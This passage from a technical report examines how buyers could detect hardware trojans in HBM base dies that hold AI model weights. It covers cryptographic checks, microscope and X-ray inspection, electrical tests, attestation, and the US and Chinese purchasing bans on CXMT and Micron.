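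| Multiplies by the weights, with SecNDP | SecNDP's checksum | Yes, but it receives the inputs | A pad for every weight, and wider storage |

The entry for StreamDQ is inferred from its published design and hasn't been tested. A MAC over the stored integers fails there, as a hash does, so the owner would instead compute MACs over weights converted in advance on a trusted machine. The base die would store these tags and return them unchanged, and the accelerator would check the converted weights against them as they arrived. Any wrong weight, scale or table entry that changed a delivered value would fail the check, even if the trojan acted only once. The test of matrix products would also work, because wrong weights would make the accelerator's result wrong. However, it would need a tolerance, unlike the MAC, because StreamDQ delivers floating-point weights.

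SecNDP is a poor match for StreamDQ. The accelerator would have to multiply each pad by the right scale and add it to the weight it received, which is about as much work as converting the weight itself. An owner who wants to hide the weights from the base die would do better to encrypt them normally and give up the conversion feature.

All these checks need a trustworthy chip to hold the secrets. SK hynix's design with 16 custom HBM stacks in place of a GPU has no such chip during text generation. The designers could add a small checking chip from another company. Testing a 4,096 by 4,096 product takes only about 0.05% of the multiplications needed to compute it, so the chip wouldn't have to be powerful. But it would have to repeat the non-linear steps between matrix multiplications and receive the inputs and outputs of every multiplication, which would add traffic to a design meant to avoid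 it.

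## Inspecting and testing a finished base die

A buyer could also try to confirm that a base die contains no trojan before running a model. Microscope images have a big advantage over electrical tests because they reveal a circuit even if its trigger has never occurred. But an HBM base die arrives bonded under 8 to 16 DRAM dies, whereas the best public experiments used single chips made on older processes.

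### Comparing a chip with its design file

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), compared images of four chips with their layout files. The researchers couldn't plant trojans in the chips because a foundry had already made them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files instead, which made the untouched chips appear to contain changes. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

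Designers build logic from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks such as a single logic gate, and close the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. On each chip, four of the ten changes imitated a logic cell added in place of filler, and six imitated one logic cell replaced by another. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They photographed it in thousands of tiles with a scanning electron microscope.
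2. Software stitched the tiles together and aligned them with the design file.
3. Wherever the file had filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections found in logic cells.
4. It compared each logic cell with a reference picture of the same type of cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
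| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. They also got 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. A person can check a few hundred pictures by eye, so the three misses matter more than the false alarms.

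In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images by comparing the exact positions of vias. This method found all 40 changes but raised more false alarms on the 65 nm chip. They then looked for cells with different functions that look alike. At 28 nm, five pairs had identical via patterns. Most of the look-alikes were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. In the layout of a small open-source processor, which they didn't manufacture, swapping two such cells disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory.

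Sharper images of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a swap. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to be more common on newer processes, though they had only one cell library from each generation. A designer can avoid the problem by not using those cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it wouldn't resemble any cell that belonged in the design. SK hynix could apply this rule to the base dies it orders from TSMC, but a buyer of the finished stack can't.

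### The distance to current base dies

After 28 nm, the process of the newest chip in the experiment, TSMC introduced 20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. SK hynix's HBM4 base die uses TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of the 16 nm one, which puts it two generations beyond 28 nm. The 3 nm process reported for NVHBM is six generations beyond 28 nm, and Samsung's 4 nm process is roughly five.

The four test chips have flat transistors, while base dies made at 12, 4 or 3 nm have FinFETs. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found only four that address FinFET chips. None covers gate-all-around transistors, the type used in Samsung's 2 nm process. They conclude that current processes "cannot be properly verified". Their review covers only published research, so commercial and government laboratories may be ahead. Micron's in-house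 HBM4 base die could be easier to inspect if it has flat transistors, but Micron hasn't said whether it does.

Size is also a problem. The 28 nm chip's imaged area was 0.962 mm², and a base die of 121 mm², the size SK hynix's researchers used for StreamDQ, is about 126 times as large. At the same rates, one microscope would need around 4,500 hours, or six months, to image the die, and the software would raise some 45,000 false alarms. The number of alarms would be lower because much of a base die consists of TSVs and interface circuits instead of standard cells. A specialised laboratory would also have faster microscopes, but smaller cells need finer images, which take longer.

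### What teardown companies can already examine

Outsiders can take HBM stacks apart and examine them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company removed a 12-high Micron HBM3E stack from an NVIDIA accelerator and examined it from the interposer through all the DRAM dies and the base die. The company used X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and delayering (removing a chip's layers one at a time). The analysis covers connection spacing, TSV density and bonding materials.

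TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* examines the circuitry of a Samsung memory taken from an Intel processor in more detail, identifying the process and foundry and mapping the main functional blocks. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* examines a DRAM die extracted from the stack of an older SK hynix product.

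Analysis like this could help a buyer check claims about the supply chain. If both TSMC and Samsung made NVHBM base dies, a laboratory could probably tell which foundry had made a particular sample. A map of functional blocks might also reveal a large unexplained circuit, but it wouldn't reveal a few altered cells. TechInsights doesn't present these products as searches for trojans.

Taking a stack apart without damaging the base die is difficult. DRAM covers one face of the die and the interposer covers the other. A 2016 ASM International article noted that chips in a stack were typically only 50 micrometres thick and rigidly bonded, so removing one intact would be a challenge. *Sample Preparation for Deprocessing of 3D Multi-Die Stacked Package* (Kor, Liu and Gan, 2020) presented techniques for delayering a thin die within a stack. But 2023 slides by Ford and Cole of Sandia National Laboratories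 still described existing tools as insufficient for 3D packages and access to the buried parts as a major issue. A buyer with enough influence could avoid this difficulty by asking for bare base dies before stacking.

### X-rays

X-rays could in principle image a base die without destroying it. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes ptychographic X-ray laminography, in which a chip rotates at an angle in an X-ray beam that illuminates many overlapping spots. Each spot produces an interference pattern, and a computer works out the three-dimensional structure that best explains all the patterns. On a 16 nm chip, the technique revealed a discrepancy that the researchers had deliberately put in the design file.

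The technique is far too slow for a whole base die. Scanning an area 40 micrometres wide at 19 nm resolution took 60 hours. At that rate, covering 121 mm² would take more than 500 years. Levi and Aeppli expect better X-ray sources and optics to eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays, which could cut the time to about 19 days. Until then, they recommend a quick, coarse scan, then a detailed one of areas of interest. That suits an engineer investigating a known fault better than a buyer who doesn't know where a trojan might be.

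The DRAM also blocks the X-rays. They penetrate only about 30 micrometres, and even the demonstration chip's silicon had to be polished down to 20 micrometres, according to the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis. Twelve DRAM dies would be about ten times too thick even if each measured only 25 micrometres. The technique also requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few buyers can use.

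Later work has improved resolution more than practicality. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm, but the researchers had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres wide out of a chip. In 2025, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods were still too slow for large-scale inspection.

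Laboratory instruments don't need a synchrotron, but they resolve less detail. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged part of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out, though they had to deposit a layer of platinum on the wafer, as described in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*. Commercial instruments typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That should be enough to check the TSVs and bumps that join the dies, which are several micrometres wide, but not the transistors in the base die.

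### What one clean sample proves

For now, then, detailed inspection destroys the stack, and the buyer has to judge the remaining units from the ones it sacrificed. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a cut-and-choose protocol, in which the buyer picks some units at random to destroy and uses the rest. If a share f of the units contains a trojan and the buyer inspects n of them perfectly, the chance of finding nothing is:

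(1 − f)ⁿ

If every unit has the trojan, one sample is enough. If 1% do, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 units to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. Inspecting them would take over 150 years on the single microscope in the earlier estimate.

A foundry prints all the dies of one design from a shared set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in every die made from them. Tampering with only 1% of the dies would normally require a second set, which costs millions of dollars on an advanced process and involves more people. Inspecting a few dies from each production batch could therefore deter a dishonest foundry, provided the buyer chooses them from its own deliveries.

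This argument applies only to the circuits. The memory maker sets repair lists and test modes separately for each stack after manufacture, so a clean sample gives no information about the settings in the next stack.

### The need for a trustworthy design

Image comparison also requires a design file that the buyer trusts. In custom HBM, the accelerator company and the memory maker may each hold only part of the design. Each could check its own part but could not tell whether the cells in the rest belonged there. The foundry has the whole file, but a match with the foundry's own copy would be weak evidence that the foundry had not altered the design.

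Without a file, a laboratory could compare several base dies, which would expose a change made to some of them but not one made to all. It could also try to reconstruct the circuit from images alone. According to Karadağ and colleagues, this requires equipment worth millions of dollars and, for perfect results, several samples of the same chip. The reconstruction produces a list of logic gates and their connections, and an analyst must then work out what the gates do. Public methods for this are hard to build on, because Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers.

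A chip can match its layout file perfectly and still contain a trojan that was in the file from the start. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, and Dorschel and colleagues also exclude dishonest employees of the design company and malicious circuit blocks from suppliers. Imaging can help SK hynix check TSMC, but it can't show an owner of model weights that SK hynix's own design is harmless. That would require reviewing the design with someone who can explain the purpose of each block.

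### Electrical tests

Electrical tests leave the stack intact, so a buyer can run them on every unit, but a trojan with a rare trigger will probably go undetected. The trigger may also be a condition that exists only once the stack is assembled, and test circuits built for single chips may not reach every layer, as Halder and Ray point out.

Many memory tests also depend on circuits inside the memory. JESD235A, an older HBM standard from JEDEC, includes a test of the wires between the accelerator and the stack. The accelerator and the memory generate the same sequence of bits, and the accelerator sends its copy across. The memory compares what arrives with its own copy and sets an error bit for each wire where the two differ. The accelerator can then read the error bits. This works well for finding a broken wire, but a malicious base die could leave the error bits at zero.

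In another mode, the memory compresses the data it receives into a short signature, which the accelerator reads and compares with the value it expects. Different data can produce the same signature, which is called aliasing. Accidental faults rarely cause aliasing, but an attacker can design a trojan to exploit it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) is about defending self-test engines against such trojans.

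The same weakness affects a programmable self-test engine like the one in Samsung's HBM4 base die. An honest maker wants to find defects in the DRAM, so a pass result from that engine is useful evidence about them, but it is poor evidence about whether the maker is honest. A buyer who suspects the base die should have the accelerator generate the test data and make the comparison, ideally with traffic that looks like a real model's, so that a trojan has no obvious sign that a test is under way.

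Buyers can also run the same workload on two GPUs of the same type with memory from different makers. If both GPUs do the operations in the same order, the results should match bit for bit. This comparison requires no design file or microscope, but it can only detect a trojan that activates during the test.

Testers can also measure power or timing, but this normally requires a reference chip known to be clean, which an HBM buyer doesn't have. Dorschel and colleagues recommend electrical tests as a cheap routine measure that complements physical inspection but can't replace it.

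### What attestation would add

A base die made on a logic process has room for a root of trust, a small security circuit that can identify the chip and report on its firmware. In a typical design, the maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware. The accelerator or a remote customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash so that nobody can replay an old answer.

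A valid signature proves the answer came from a device holding the certified key. If the root of trust works correctly, it also proves which firmware the chip loaded. This would help detect counterfeit or swapped stacks. The signed report could also include the settings that worry an inspector most, such as the repair list and whether the self-test engine is locked.

Attestation wouldn't prove that the circuit is unmodified, because the hash covers only firmware. If a foundry altered the base die before the memory maker installed the key, the chip would still have a genuine key and a correct firmware hash. A dishonest memory maker could also design a root of trust that signs false reports.

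The components for attestation exist. Rambus describes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, as a common foundation for identity and attestation across data-centre chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, written by a supplier, proposes a small root of trust in every chip of a package, so that attestation covers the whole package instead of only the main processor.

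There is no public sign that an HBM standard requires attestation. JEDEC's announcement of HBM4 in April 2025 emphasised bandwidth, efficiency and capacity, and the security feature Tom's Hardware describes is a refresh function that protects against Rowhammer. HBM stacks contain an identification code, but without a signature another chip could return the same code. A customer ordering a custom base die could still ask for attestation.

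### What each kind of buyer can check

| Check | Hyperscaler that owns the base-die design | Buyer of finished GPUs | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare images with the design | Yes, for the parts it has on file | No, but can compare samples with one another | No |
| Destroy random samples | Yes, perhaps as bare dies | Yes, at the cost of whole GPUs | No |
| Exclude look-alike cells | Yes | No | No |
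| Test the memory | Yes, with circuits in its own accelerator | Yes, mainly through software | Only on machines it rents |
| Get attestation from the base die | Can specify it | Only if the supplier offers it | Only through the cloud provider |

A hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, is in the strongest position if it owns the design. It could exclude look-alike cells, have a laboratory image bare dies from each batch, and put an independent check in its accelerator. These measures would protect it well against a dishonest foundry, at least on processes that laboratories can image. It would still have to trust the memory maker's part of the base die and the DRAM dies above it, unless the contract included those layouts too.

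A company that buys finished GPUs can hire a teardown laboratory and compare GPUs whose memory comes from different makers. Standard HBM suits this buyer better than a custom part because more customers could share the cost of examining it. Either way, the buyer would learn more about who made the chip than about whether every cell in it is legitimate.

A cloud customer can't touch the hardware and may not know which company made the memory, and the GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the base die's circuits. A customer who controls the software on a rented machine would probably do better to check the calculations, for example with the random test of matrix products, while keeping the test's secret values out of HBM. Someone who uses a model only through a provider's interface can't run such checks and has to rely on the provider.

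## Government restrictions on Micron and CXMT

Most buyers can't confirm that a base die is free of trojans, but they can refuse to buy from a company they distrust. Two governments have taken this approach with memory makers. In 2023, China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. A US law will stop federal agencies from buying chips from three Chinese companies, including the DRAM maker CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), from December 2027. Neither measure rests on published evidence of a malicious circuit in a memory chip.

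### China's review of Micron

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023. The CAC's notice, translated in DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), said the review was meant to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure and guard against hidden problems in products. *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, gives the legal basis as the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures.

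Seven weeks later, on 21 May, the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed its security review. It said the products had "serious network security risks" and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. China defines critical information infrastructure broadly, so the order could affect telecoms, transport and finance, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*.

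The CAC published no technical evidence. JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) notes that its statement gave no details of the risks, and South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* adds that it didn't identify the affected products. Without product names, an outside engineer wouldn't know what to examine, because Micron sold both plain memory chips and solid-state drives. A network security flaw is much easier to imagine in a drive, which has a controller that runs firmware, than in a DRAM chip.

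During the review, Micron said it was cooperating fully. After the decision, it said it had received the CAC's notice and looked forward to continuing discussions. The US Commerce Department said the CAC's claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

A web search in December 2026 found no official statement that China had lifted or changed the order. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms* that in June 2026 China also barred government purchases of products from 46 US companies, with an exemption for US-invested firms operating in China. It is unclear whether Micron is one of the 46.

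### Section 5949

The US restriction is section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023, which names CXMT, the flash memory maker YMTC and the foundry SMIC. It takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes US federal procurement rules, proposed how to apply it in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), published on 17 February, and took comments until 20 April. A web search in December found no final rule.

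Under the proposal, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include a chip "designed, produced, or provided by" one of the three companies. For critical systems, such as those used in intelligence and weapons, the ban also covers products that use other products containing such a chip. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone that contains a banned chip.

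The ban applies to purchases of any size and to off-the-shelf goods. It also covers commercial IT services, so it probably extends to AI models that an agency uses through a cloud provider whose servers contain CXMT memory. Agencies can keep equipment they already own and continue to buy parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. An agency head can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no affordable alternative exists and the waiver wouldn't endanger critical national security interests.

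Suppliers must make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify that their products comply. A company that doesn't know where its chips come from asks its immediate suppliers, who make their own inquiries and certify the answer. The company can rely on that certificate without an independent audit unless it has reason to doubt it. The FAR Council considered requiring proof such as hardware bills of materials, which list the components in a product, but decided against it for now because of the cost and how much the electronics industry currently uses them. It estimates that the rule will cost businesses and the government about $1.9 billion over ten years without that requirement.

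This procedure is weak for HBM because there are several companies between the agency and the maker of the base die. A server maker would ask the accelerator company, which would ask the memory maker, which would ask the foundry. If one of them gave a false answer, the companies above it could pass the answer on in good faith.

### CXMT's and Huawei's HBM

CXMT has only recently begun making HBM. In October 2026 it sent engineering samples of HBM3E to two designers of AI accelerators, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Late that month it was still preparing to start production, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). By early December it was making limited quantities, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). The same article puts CXMT's yield, the share of output that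 works, at 20% to 30%, and SK hynix's at roughly 70%. If both figures refer to finished stacks, CXMT has to start 33 to 50 stacks to get ten good ones, while SK hynix needs about 14. The Reuters report gives CXMT's yield as a little over 20%.

CXMT plans to start HBM3E production despite low yields, which a company would normally improve first. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to China's memory shortage. US export rules limit shipments of foreign HBM to China, and other restrictions limit CXMT's access to manufacturing equipment.

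Huawei said in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 series of AI accelerators would use HBM it had developed itself, but it didn't name the company that makes the DRAM. A buyer would have to find out who manufactured that memory before checking it against a list of banned companies.

A Chinese bank that counts as critical infrastructure can buy from CXMT but not Micron, while a US agency will soon be barred from buying from CXMT but can still buy from Micron. Both governments' concerns could be justified, since either government might press a company on its own territory to tamper with exports, as Clements and Lao warned in 2018. But neither has shown that one company's chips are less likely to contain Trojans than the other's, so an owner of model weights in a third country has little technical reason to adopt either government's restrictions.

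For now, section 5949 will have little direct effect on HBM in the United States, because CXMT makes so little HBM and its first known customers for it are Chinese. Ordinary CXMT DRAM in servers and laptops is a more likely problem for federal suppliers.

### Applying the rules to a divided stack

The phrase "designed, produced, or provided by" covers different stages of a chip's production, so it suits HBM better than wording that bans a brand. The ban also covers products that contain a banned chip. The table applies the proposed wording to hypothetical stacks.

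| Hypothetical stack | Would section 5949 cover it? |
|---|---|
| CXMT core dies on another company's base die | Yes, because CXMT produced the core dies |
| Samsung core dies on a base die that SMIC fabricated | Yes, because SMIC produced the base die |
| A base die that CXMT designed and TSMC fabricated | Yes, because CXMT designed it |
| Dies from unlisted companies that CXMT only stacked and tested | Unclear, because stacking may or may not count as producing |
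| A base die with one circuit block from a CXMT subsidiary | Unclear, because the subsidiary designed only part of the die |
| Dies that unlisted companies designed, made and stacked | No |

Section 5949 also lets the government add companies that it determines are connected to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. For these additions, the proposed definition covers chips that the company "produced or provided" but omits "designed". If the government listed a design company that had licensed a memory controller to an unlisted memory maker, the memory maker could put that controller in its base die, and the finished stack would probably be legal to buy. This gap would matter more as custom HBM separates design from manufacture.

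China's order is harder to apply because the public statements refer simply to Micron's products. It would presumably cover a Micron HBM4E stack with a TSMC base die, but not an SK hynix stack with one. If someone at TSMC tampered with both dies, the order would keep out only the Micron stack. It is also unclear from the statements whether an operator may buy another company's server with Micron memory inside.

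Both measures can keep out trojans inserted by a named company, whether on its own or under government pressure, but not those inserted by a dishonest employee at an approved foundry or by an approved memory maker.

US export controls distinguish between the stages of chip production. US authorities already presume that certain advanced chips need an export licence if their designers are not "approved" or "authorized". An update that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the companies that fabricate and package such chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls aim to keep advanced chips away from China, not to find trojans, but they make fabricators and packagers consider who designed a chip.

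The FAR Council has drafted disclosure requirements that a procurement rule could extend to base dies. Under the draft, a supplier that discloses a banned chip must identify, if it can, the facilities that designed, fabricated, assembled, packaged and tested it, but doesn't have to give those details for any other chip. If agencies required this information for every HBM stack in a critical system, they would know which companies they were relying on, but they would still need technical inspection to learn whether a die matched its design.

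### Gaps for private owners of model weights

Section 5949 restricts federal purchases, so it doesn't stop an AI company from running its own models on machines with CXMT memory. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, even a federal contractor doesn't face a blanket ban on using the chips itself.

The proposal requires some federal contractors to warn their private customers about banned chips, but the duty covers only chip designers that buy from SMIC or from companies the government lists later, not those that buy from CXMT or YMTC. An accelerator company might therefore have to tell its private customers if SMIC made its base dies, but would not have to if it bought complete HBM stacks from CXMT, unless those stacks contained parts from another listed company.

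In July 2026, two members of Congress, John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, proposed a much wider ban. Among other recommendations, they asked the Commerce Secretary to prohibit US companies from buying DRAM or HBM from CXMT or YMTC for AI systems and data centres (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). The ban would cover many private owners of model weights, but it would still identify risky memory by its supplier.

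### Distrust of a country and evidence about a chip

The FAR Council argues that chip production offers many opportunities to insert hardware backdoors and malicious firmware, and that the risks become much harder to find and reduce once the chip is inside a product. This is a fair description of HBM, but it applies to Samsung, Micron and TSMC as much as to CXMT. The case for singling out CXMT rests on its ties to the Chinese state, which suggest who might order tampering but don't show whether a chip has been tampered with.

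A government can still reasonably ban chips on that evidence alone. A trojan with a rare trigger would probably pass every test a buyer could run, so a government that waited for proof might never act. However, other buyers learn nothing new about the chips from such a ban, and a company's absence from the list doesn't mean anyone has checked its products.

The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies concerns alleged military ties and gives no information about CXMT's circuits. Changes to the list in 2026 suggest that such lists depend little on technical findings. On 13 February, the Pentagon posted an update that removed CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within hours without public explanation, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the list published in June included both companies.

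### The case that these measures were trade policy

Many people in China saw the Micron decision as retaliation. Asia Times reports that commenters on Chinese news and social media sites linked it to US controls on technology exports, but these commenters had no special knowledge of the regulator's motives. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, quotes experts who called the decision an individual case that wasn't aimed at any country. The CAC's silence about products and risks is better evidence of retaliation than the comments, because a regulator that had found a specific flaw could have named the affected products without explaining how to exploit it.

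The security explanation remains possible. Regulators often withhold details of a flaw to avoid helping attackers, and critical infrastructure is a sensible place to start restrictions. The public record fits retaliation at least as well, but it doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

The economic motive for US restrictions is clearest in the 2026 dispute over Apple. Memory prices had quadrupled, and Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*), although no law stopped it from buying (Qi, 2026, *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips*). Moolenaar and Whitesides objected that purchases would subsidise China's military and expose Western manufacturers to state-subsidised competition. They wanted export controls to ensure that Chinese memory makers "will never catch up to their Western counterparts".

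A group of senators went further and asked Apple not to use the chips even in devices sold only in China, according to *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A trojan in a phone that never leaves China would pose little threat to Americans, so the request makes more sense as a way to deny CXMT revenue and keep Apple from depending on it.

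These arguments came more than three years after Congress passed section 5949, so they don't prove why Congress passed it. The exemption for equipment already in use suggests that lawmakers worried more about future dependence than about trojans in chips agencies already had, though the cost of replacing so much equipment could also explain the exemption.

A ban on CXMT's memory keeps out any trojan that CXMT put in it, even if the ban's motive is trade. But if the motive is trade, a trade deal could end the ban without anyone having examined a chip.
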